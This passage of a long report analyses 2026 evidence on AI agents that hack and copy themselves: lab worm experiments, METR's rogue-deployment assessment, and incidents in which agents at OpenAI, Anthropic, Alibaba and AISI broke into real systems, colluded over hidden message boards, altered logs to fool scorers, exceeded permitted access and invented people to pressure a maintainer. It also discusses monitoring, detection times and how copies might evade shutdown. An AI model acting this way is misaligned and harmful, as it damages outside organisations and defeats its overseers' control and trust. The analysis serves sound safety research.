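The Toronto team also argues that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims' machines do the computing. If so, such a worm could spread without earning money and renting compute, which is a large part of METR's account of rogue replication, and without passing the identity checks that the models failed in RepliBench. It would still need to find machines with suitable chips, which Palisade considers the likely bottleneck. Few servers reachable over the internet have them, and fewer still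 are as badly protected as the ones in these tests.

### Nobody watching, nothing hidden

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no instructions to hide and no means of doing so, and they avoided improvements that would have made it stealthier without helping to answer their research question. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the experiment did not measure how well an AI-driven worm could escape notice. Palisade's targets had none of the monitoring or layered protection that a real company would normally have.

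Outside experts focused on this gap. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calls the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He thinks even basic monitoring could have detected some of its activity. Dan Lahav, head of the security company Irregular, said in the article in The Star that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off defences.

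The Toronto researchers agree that their prototype left consistent traces, which a company's monitoring could look for. But they say these traces result from limits they set themselves, and that a real attacker could have the model work on avoiding detection just as it works on getting in. This is plausible, since the tasks call for similar skills, but it is a prediction. An agent learns quickly whether a break-in worked, whereas it may not find out that somebody has noticed it until the machine goes offline.

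In response to the same objection, Palisade argues that companies that use AI often move large models and run them on the same kind of chip, so an extra copy might not stand out. Palisade also argues that copying is faster than detection. Each copying step took 30 to 60 minutes, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, a single machine could produce about 14 new copies in ten days.

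However, the ten-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and many human intruders try to avoid detection. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre chips, which somebody is probably paying for and expects to use. The owner of a busy server might notice the copy within hours, when other jobs slow down or fail, though a copy on an idle, forgotten server might go unnoticed for months.

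Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, told Goldman that the need to move large model files still gives defenders an edge, but that this edge will shrink as models get smaller. In October, Zhou and Freeman examined whether a worm like the Toronto one, which they cite as prior work, needs data-centre chips.

In the Toronto experiment, the worm changed its own code several times after an attack or a copying attempt had failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was using. Nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore put their containment where the worm couldn't reach it, and compared the worm's logs with direct checks of the machines. The changes served the attack, so they aren't evidence of hiding. But an owner can't assume that software running on an infected machine will still report the infection as intended.

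Edits like these could also supply the variation that copies would need to evolve by natural selection. The experiment did not show that later copies inherited the edits or spread better because of them.

### Agents that did as they were told

In both experiments, people designed the agents to spread and launched them. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the near-term worry is criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks, not a frontier model roaming the internet. He considers replication infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Mythos, because such a model needs so much hardware.

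Palisade also distinguishes the danger of someone deliberately releasing a self-copying agent from that of a frontier model acting on its own. Deliberate release requires only a capable open-weight model and a few dollars an hour for the first machine. The experiments are much stronger evidence for this danger than for the other, and they used models that people could already download in the spring of 2026.

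Even for deliberate release, the results do not amount to an observed attack. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) sorts evidence about AI agents by where it was obtained, and distinguishes a worm in a laboratory from uncontrolled spread on the public internet. He also warns that an attack path remains hypothetical if researchers have demonstrated its steps only in separate controlled tests. Palisade's chain is a partial exception, since one continuous run included breaking in, copying and repeating the process. The run did not include finding the targets, because Palisade had arranged for each new machine to appear at the same address.

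David Lie, a computer scientist at Toronto who reviewed the worm paper but did not work on it, calls it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He stresses that the same abilities can find and repair weaknesses. Computer owners are still advised, much as before, to install security updates quickly, use strong passwords with a second form of identification, and limit which machines can reach each other. These measures would have removed many of the openings on the Toronto network, all of which the researchers had planted.

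## 2026: AI agents using computers without permission

The Toronto worm and Palisade's agents broke into computers because researchers had told them to. During 2026, agents at several organisations also got into computers that nobody had meant them to touch, sometimes while real security staff were watching. Unlike the experiments, these incidents provide evidence about how likely agents are to do this without being told to, and whether they are detected. None of the organisations involved has reported that an agent copied a model's weights to another machine.

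### Two cases from the spring

In March 2026, news outlets reported on a passage in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about ROME, an experimental coding agent built by teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Without being asked to, ROME had tried during training to mine cryptocurrency (running calculations on chips to earn digital currency) and had opened a hidden connection to an outside server.

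The company noticed only because its firewall flagged strange activity from the training servers, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the researchers first took the activity for an ordinary security breach and then traced it to the model.

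ROME has 30 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a single H100 could hold it. Size would not have been much of an obstacle if ROME had tried to copy itself elsewhere. But the accounts describe it diverting chips it was already running on, not copying itself.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with an old warning that powerful AIs will pursue useful things such as money and compute, whatever their final goal. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* calls the mining a side effect of training that rewards results, not a conscious decision. Both explanations could be right, but it isn't obvious how mining would help an agent with a programming task, so why ROME mined cryptocurrency remains unclear.

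In April, Anthropic described an escape in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model. In a test, an early version of the model was told to get out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The researcher learned of the escape from the model's message, and Anthropic reported no copying of weights. The escape is evidence that the model was able to get out, but because it had been told to, only the posting is evidence of what it tends to do unprompted.

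### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

By then METR had begun to examine whether agents could run without permission inside the companies that made them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR ran its own tests and drew on published work and an exercise at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside the company imagining he was an evil Claude and looking for a way to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

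METR organised the evidence by means (what harm agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It found that on hard tasks, agents often broke the rules they had been given and acted deceptively, which bears on motive. Their judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts, which limits their means.

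METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run without permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Such a deployment would probably not have lasted once the company tried to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

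The conclusion is a judgement about what agents could have done, not a report of an actual rogue deployment. Wiblin states it more strongly, omitting "plausibly" and adding that the models would be acting "in pursuit of their own independent goals". Breaking rules to finish a hard task shows that an agent is willing to misbehave, but not that it has an independent goal.

METR also discloses how far it depended on the companies. Any of them could have left the exercise without the public knowing, and each could remove or anonymise its own confidential information. METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. These arrangements would tend to make the report too reassuring. However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR stands by its conclusions.

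### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

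Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software to the test machines. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents gave one another assignments, vetoed each other's plans and eventually began signing messages to prevent impersonation. One agent whose time was running out passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which later directed much of the work.

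Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They spent days trying to deceive that check, but OpenAI had not included it, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other agents' attempts, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent gained access to several Hugging Face accounts, and the next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 production servers and downloaded some private data and code.

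Among 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. That rate applies only to agents that had found the board, most of which were already trying to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. A few agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

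Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main organisers. METR suspects that some process outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had put small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but the model itself was running at OpenAI, so each attacking agent stopped when its run ended. If the agents had set up working copies of themselves elsewhere, ending those runs would have had much less effect.

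METR does not describe any copying of model weights, but it was not asked to examine how far the intrusion went. OpenAI did examine this, and it lists credentials, data and code among the things the agents took. It does not list weights, but its summary of the incident does not explicitly rule out that they were copied.

### A better score rather than survival

METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The AI tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for roughly 30%.

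The agents' treatment of their own runs is further evidence against a survival motive. Some experiments could permanently crash an agent or ruin its chance of passing, and the organisers looked for volunteers with little time left. One told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" after considering whether to end its run early to help the others, even though it still had a very large budget.

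An agent that is willing to end one run may still belong to a group that wants to preserve itself. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 also don't mind being shut down, while the collective tries to survive. But the group in METR's account was trying to beat a scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face lost support partly because it wasn't producing anything useful for that.

Agents trying to improve their scores still sought access that would be useful for almost any goal. In the same sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computers, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent with no interest in survival might likewise copy itself if copies would improve its score. The agents in the Shanghai tests copied themselves because it helped them keep a service running.

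The agents' instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and the agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it was carrying on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." The agents were therefore not simply following instructions, which is how some sceptics explain such cases. METR found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent did so.

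METR found that agents had altered the records of their own work in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, to deceive the automatic scorer. All of these alterations were small and obvious tests, though METR could have missed subtler cases. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks that were in their way, but rarely about hiding from people. An agent trying to keep copies of itself running for months would have to do much more to stay hidden.

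METR's evidence is weakened by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read themselves, so they used Sol to read it. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The researchers also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

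Other evidence besides that classification supports the main conclusion about motive, though. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, as one would expect if agents joined mainly because they were stuck.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers

From 13 to 19 July, agents also worked their way into OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July they gained full administrative control of a group of research computers that supported the test machines. These computers are part of the system that carries out an agent's commands, which is normally separate from the computers that hold the weights.

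On the same day, agents built on a different unreleased model found access credentials and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the server that hosted the message board. This was a form of persistence without replication, because what the earlier agents had learned and stolen remained available after their runs ended.

OpenAI also erased an older message board when it rebuilt the server in early July, but agents had created a new one by 8 July. The model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks when the older board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication. Deleting the messages did not change the model's weights, so it could still have the habit of communicating without authorisation.

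OpenAI stopped six workloads that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and rebuilt the affected computers. OpenAI does not describe any of the workloads as a copy of a model. It had launched the agents itself, although it didn't know what they were doing, so the case isn't clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But the case makes METR's spring judgement about opportunity more convincing, because agents inside a developer gained the kind of control that a rogue deployment would need. METR did not investigate this second intrusion.

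OpenAI also had some trouble tracking its own authorised copies. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the model family was shut down and the weights were locked, but staff later found another saved version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Models that thought the internet was a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports six runs in which Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the test environment's provider.

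Three models behaved differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
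- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic warns against drawing a trend from three cases, since each model had a different task.

Anthropic is more explicit about copying than OpenAI, writing that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape" in any of these cases. The Mythos 5 case resembles the spread of a worm in one respect, because 15 real systems installed and ran its software within about an hour. But the software was a small program, and the model stayed where it was. Mythos 5 also tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, then found a free way round the problem.

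The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing models with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left messages and accounts for other agents, and later agents used them. AISI reports no copying of a model and says no agent tried to break out of the test environment. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

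Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and ten in 122 is about one in 12. The second rate is about 2,000 times the first, but the test conditions differed too much to conclude that the models at AISI were that much more inclined to misbehave. In most of Anthropic's runs, the model probably never encountered a real target, whereas AISI gave every agent open internet access. Agents at AISI also left behind messages and accounts that influenced other runs. Neither rate is a good guide to ordinary use, because both testers had switched off safeguards that customers' models have.

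### Who noticed, and how soon

| Case | Who or what noticed | How soon | Were weights copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | The company's firewall | During training | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The researcher, from the model's message | When the message arrived | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands; OpenAI made the connection after nine | None reported |
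| OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI's security monitoring | On the seventh day | None reported |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to about three months | No, according to Anthropic |
| AISI's tests | AISI's security monitoring | Up to three days, then about an hour to contain | None reported |

Hugging Face detected its intrusion quickly by ordinary standards, since Palisade cites a median detection time of ten days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The agents had used only basic techniques and made no particular effort to hide, so an intruder can go undetected about as easily when nobody is looking for it as when it uses stealth.

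OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using a message board to move around the network, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, repaired some weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the people leading the response did not understand the significance of the message board.

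The headline of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) fits the events, because detection worked several times but the decisions that followed did not. Better detection would also have helped. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in much of its training and internal coding, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though it improved those monitors after it knew what to look for.

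The Record, a security news site, reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the attack, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack otherwise. Hugging Face complained that its own work had been blocked while the attacker was "bound by no usage policy". OpenAI might still have identified the attack alone, since its own alert on 19 July led it to files containing Hugging Face credentials. But Hugging Face confirmed the connection, and OpenAI would probably have taken longer without its help.

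### The incidents and the Agent-2 finding

In 2026, AI agents did the kind of hacking the Agent-2 finding describes against real companies, though nobody had told them to attack those companies. At OpenAI, far more agents also worked together than in the laboratory experiments.

No published account describes agents setting up lasting copies of a model elsewhere. The agents left accounts, credentials, notes and small programs, and people could remove these or stop the model that used them. Some intrusions went unnoticed for days or months because people were looking in the wrong place or misjudged what they saw. Agent-2, by contrast, would have to stay hidden from defenders who knew that it might be there.

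The agents' motives also differ from those in the scenario. The agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were mostly trying to finish a test, not to survive or replicate. ROME's motive is the least clear. This is reassuring about the danger of agents seeking to replicate, but it also means that agents can attack real companies without any of the ambitions the scenario gives its later models.

### Repairs and explanations

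Whenever OpenAI trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

Anthropic paused its external hacking tests and some of its training. It added a monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. A false statement about the environment had helped to mislead Claude, and an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

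The companies disagree somewhat about what went wrong. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in a way that let them continue and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because an open connection explains how Claude reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that one was real.

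Both companies suspect that training contributed. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers increased during a training run that contributed to its main model. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can be enough to produce such behaviour, though not that it caused any particular incident.

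OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, which describe the warnings of May and June differently. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says that they "should have".

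## October 2026: small models on household devices

Palisade Research expected a shortage of suitable chips to limit self-copying agents. Only five of the 33 machines on the Toronto worm's network were meant to have such a chip. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a study of whether an agent needs these chips. Smart ovens, security cameras and TV streaming boxes all contain computers, and many are badly protected. An AI that could run on them would not have to rent hardware, as the agents in METR's threat model do, or find a server with the right chip.

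Frontier models are far too big for household devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have more than 5 trillion weights. The cheap television boxes in the study had 4 gigabytes of memory each, so the leading model in *AI 2027* would fill at least 750 of them. The study is therefore about small open-weight models, whose weights are public and don't need to be stolen.

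### Running on the devices and spreading between them

Zhou and Freeman tested running and spreading separately. To see whether a useful model could run on such hardware, they split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so the boxes together produced about one word every three and a half seconds.

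In another test, a model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. A conventional worm can do this only if its author has prepared it for each type. The result doesn't show how often an attempt on any one device would succeed.

To test spreading, the researchers made eight cloud computers behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Stronger models also completed the process, but no other open-weight model did. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

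GLM-5.2 is too big for the cheap boxes unless a great many of them share the work. Models small enough to run on household devices couldn't yet complete the process, even in this test. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this in a sentence Saxton quotes: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. According to Nolan, the first copies succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and some later generations succeeded up to 84% of the time. At 45%, about one attempt in 11 would get through three set-ups in a row, compared with about six in ten at 84%. The typical gain may be smaller, since 84% is the highest figure. But with such notes, a population of copies could improve without anyone retraining the model.

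### What the spreading test left out

The agents didn't have to break in, because the researchers had left the target machines open without a password. Saxton reports that the researchers therefore call the results an upper bound. In this respect the test is closer to the Fudan experiments, in which the agents had valid credentials, than to Palisade's or the Toronto team's.

Leaving out the break-in is less unrealistic for household devices than for a company's servers. Criminals already run botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under remote control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that one botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. Security on such devices is evidently poor, but we can't infer from Kimwolf's size how many of them a small model could get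 into by itself.

The eight machines were also on one small, isolated network. Real household devices are in different homes, usually behind a router that blocks unexpected connections. The researchers had told the worm to spread, so the test measured capability and gives no information about its propensity to spread without being told to.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small, freely available models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This extends the trend by less than three months, so it is a much safer extrapolation than Amodei's 2024 forecast, which extended up to four years ahead.

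GLM-5.2 is a demanding standard, though. Z.ai released it in June 2026, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. A small model would have to match, within about six months, a model that was close to the best on the market.

A small model might pass the eight-machine test before it equalled GLM-5.2 in general, because the least capable model that could pass lies somewhere between the small models that failed and GLM-5.2. But small models are weakest at joining steps together, and, as Amodei pointed out in 2024, small chances of error add up over a long task. A small model could therefore perform nearly as well as GLM-5.2 on single steps and still fail most trials.

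Even a model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have passed a test on systems that were left unsecured. Zhou and Freeman are more cautious about what would follow, writing that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". Headlines saying that small models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices tend to conflate the two claims.

On 5 December the forecast still had almost four weeks to run. The most direct check would be to repeat the eight-machine test with the newest small models. Saxton's home experiment of 20 October bears only slightly on the forecast. He put a model with one billion weights on the inexpensive computer that runs some of his house, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the model on the television boxes. It passed six of his eight checks. But when he asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its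 list of three permitted devices, it produced the command instead of refusing. A version with four billion weights needed more memory than the computer had free.

Saxton didn't test replication, and his model was far smaller than most of the models the forecast covers. But his experiment does illustrate the difficulty with cheap hardware. A model small enough to run quickly on it may make too many mistakes for a long task, while a more capable one may run very slowly or not at all.

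### Hard to switch off, but slow

Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off". A developer can cut off an agent that depends on the developer's servers, and police can seize the server from which criminals control a botnet. Neither step would stop copies that each had their own weights. Some conventional botnets already work without a central server by passing orders from one device to another, but an AI worm could also choose its next step without orders.

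The disadvantage is speed. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more to make, and simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. The Toronto worm called its model hundreds of times for each target. If an agent made 300 calls and wrote 100 tokens each time, then at the speed of the television boxes it would need:

300 × 100 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 77,000 seconds, or about 21 hours

That leaves out the time the model would need to read the results of its commands.

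Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become two million in about nine weeks. In the simple growth model, a population copying at that rate would still shrink if people removed each copy within about four days on average. Four days would be plenty of time for a company with a security team, but few people ever check a television box for intruders.

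Even a very large network of these devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that one the size of Kimwolf would match about 40 H100 chips, only two more than it takes to hold a single copy of the leading model in *AI 2027*. Renting 40 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $700,000 a year. For a criminal with money, that would be much simpler than hijacking two million devices, so the devices would mainly be useful to an agent or person who couldn't pay or wanted to hide from cloud companies.

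Such a network might also try to get better hardware. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes Anthropic's concern that future systems could break into data centres to speed up their growth. The experiments did not demonstrate this. An AI that tried it would again face the problem that household devices were supposed to avoid, which is that data-centre chips have owners who pay for them and tend to monitor their use.

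### What security specialists made of it

Some of the best-known criticism came before the study and responded to a much larger claim. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might hijack the whole internet and turn it into a lasting botnet. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A few days later, Sabin (2026) asked specialists about this warning in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*.

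Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought such a takeover nearly impossible, because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any plot if they don't have to show how it would happen. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said defenders have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because an AI swarm needs a model and compute. The provider of a commercial model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing, whereas a conventional botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices.

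The October study supplies some of the detail that Notch found missing, and Reuters describes it as apparently the first attempt to explain how Amodei's botnet might come about. It also weakens part of Lee's argument, since the owners of the hijacked devices would pay for the computing. But compute would still limit the attackers, because household devices provide so little of it. A network of two million devices with the power of 40 chips would fall far short of controlling the whole internet, so the study gives Amodei's larger claim little support.

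Others whom Sabin interviewed were more worried. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". That is a fair point, because doing damage doesn't always require much intelligence. Existing botnets send spam and knock websites offline with very simple programs.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticised the study, objecting that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target machines were open. Nolan quotes him accusing the researchers of setting up the experiment to succeed and adding that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline".

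His first two objections would apply to almost any capability test, including Palisade's, and such tests are still useful for finding out what an agent can do. The open machines are a more serious weakness, though the researchers disclosed it. He is also partly right about the headline. The study's title says AI models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre, which is easy to read as a claim about the present, but its first sentence says small models may be months away from being able to do so. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models that compete with the open-weight ones it is warning about.

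Another response is that the danger already exists in a simpler form. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". One precedent is Mirai, a worm that built a huge botnet out of household devices in 2016. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), considers Anthropic's finding "necessarily tempered" by the difficulties the experiments revealed. It still thinks AI worms could be a much greater threat than Mirai, because a model could adapt its attack to each device.

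The comparison with Mirai is a good guide for devices that are already easy to hijack. Conventional malware can take those over sooner than a model that needs a day per copy, and the model's intelligence would leave their owners no worse off. An AI worm would add the most risk for devices that nobody has yet written an attack for, or where a patch has blocked the old attack. How much risk it would add depends on how well small models can break into devices, which the spreading test did not measure.

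### Defences

Defenders can look for transfers of the weights because the files are large. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate, and could quarantine customers whose devices are infected. It would be unusual, for example, for a television box to send several gigabytes to a stranger's television box, although receiving that much video in an evening is normal.

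Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm might avoid those transfers by downloading its weights again from a public site. It would then depend on the site, which could block the downloads, and so lose some of the advantage of having no central point.

Quarantine would be awkward because the provider would have to restrict a paying customer who had done nothing wrong and might not know which device was responsible. A better defence would be to stop the devices from accepting strangers' commands. Saxton points out that the model in Anthropic's test spread through an opening that the researchers had left. Manufacturers can close such openings in new products by requiring a login, but that doesn't protect the cheap devices already in people's homes, many of which will never receive an update.
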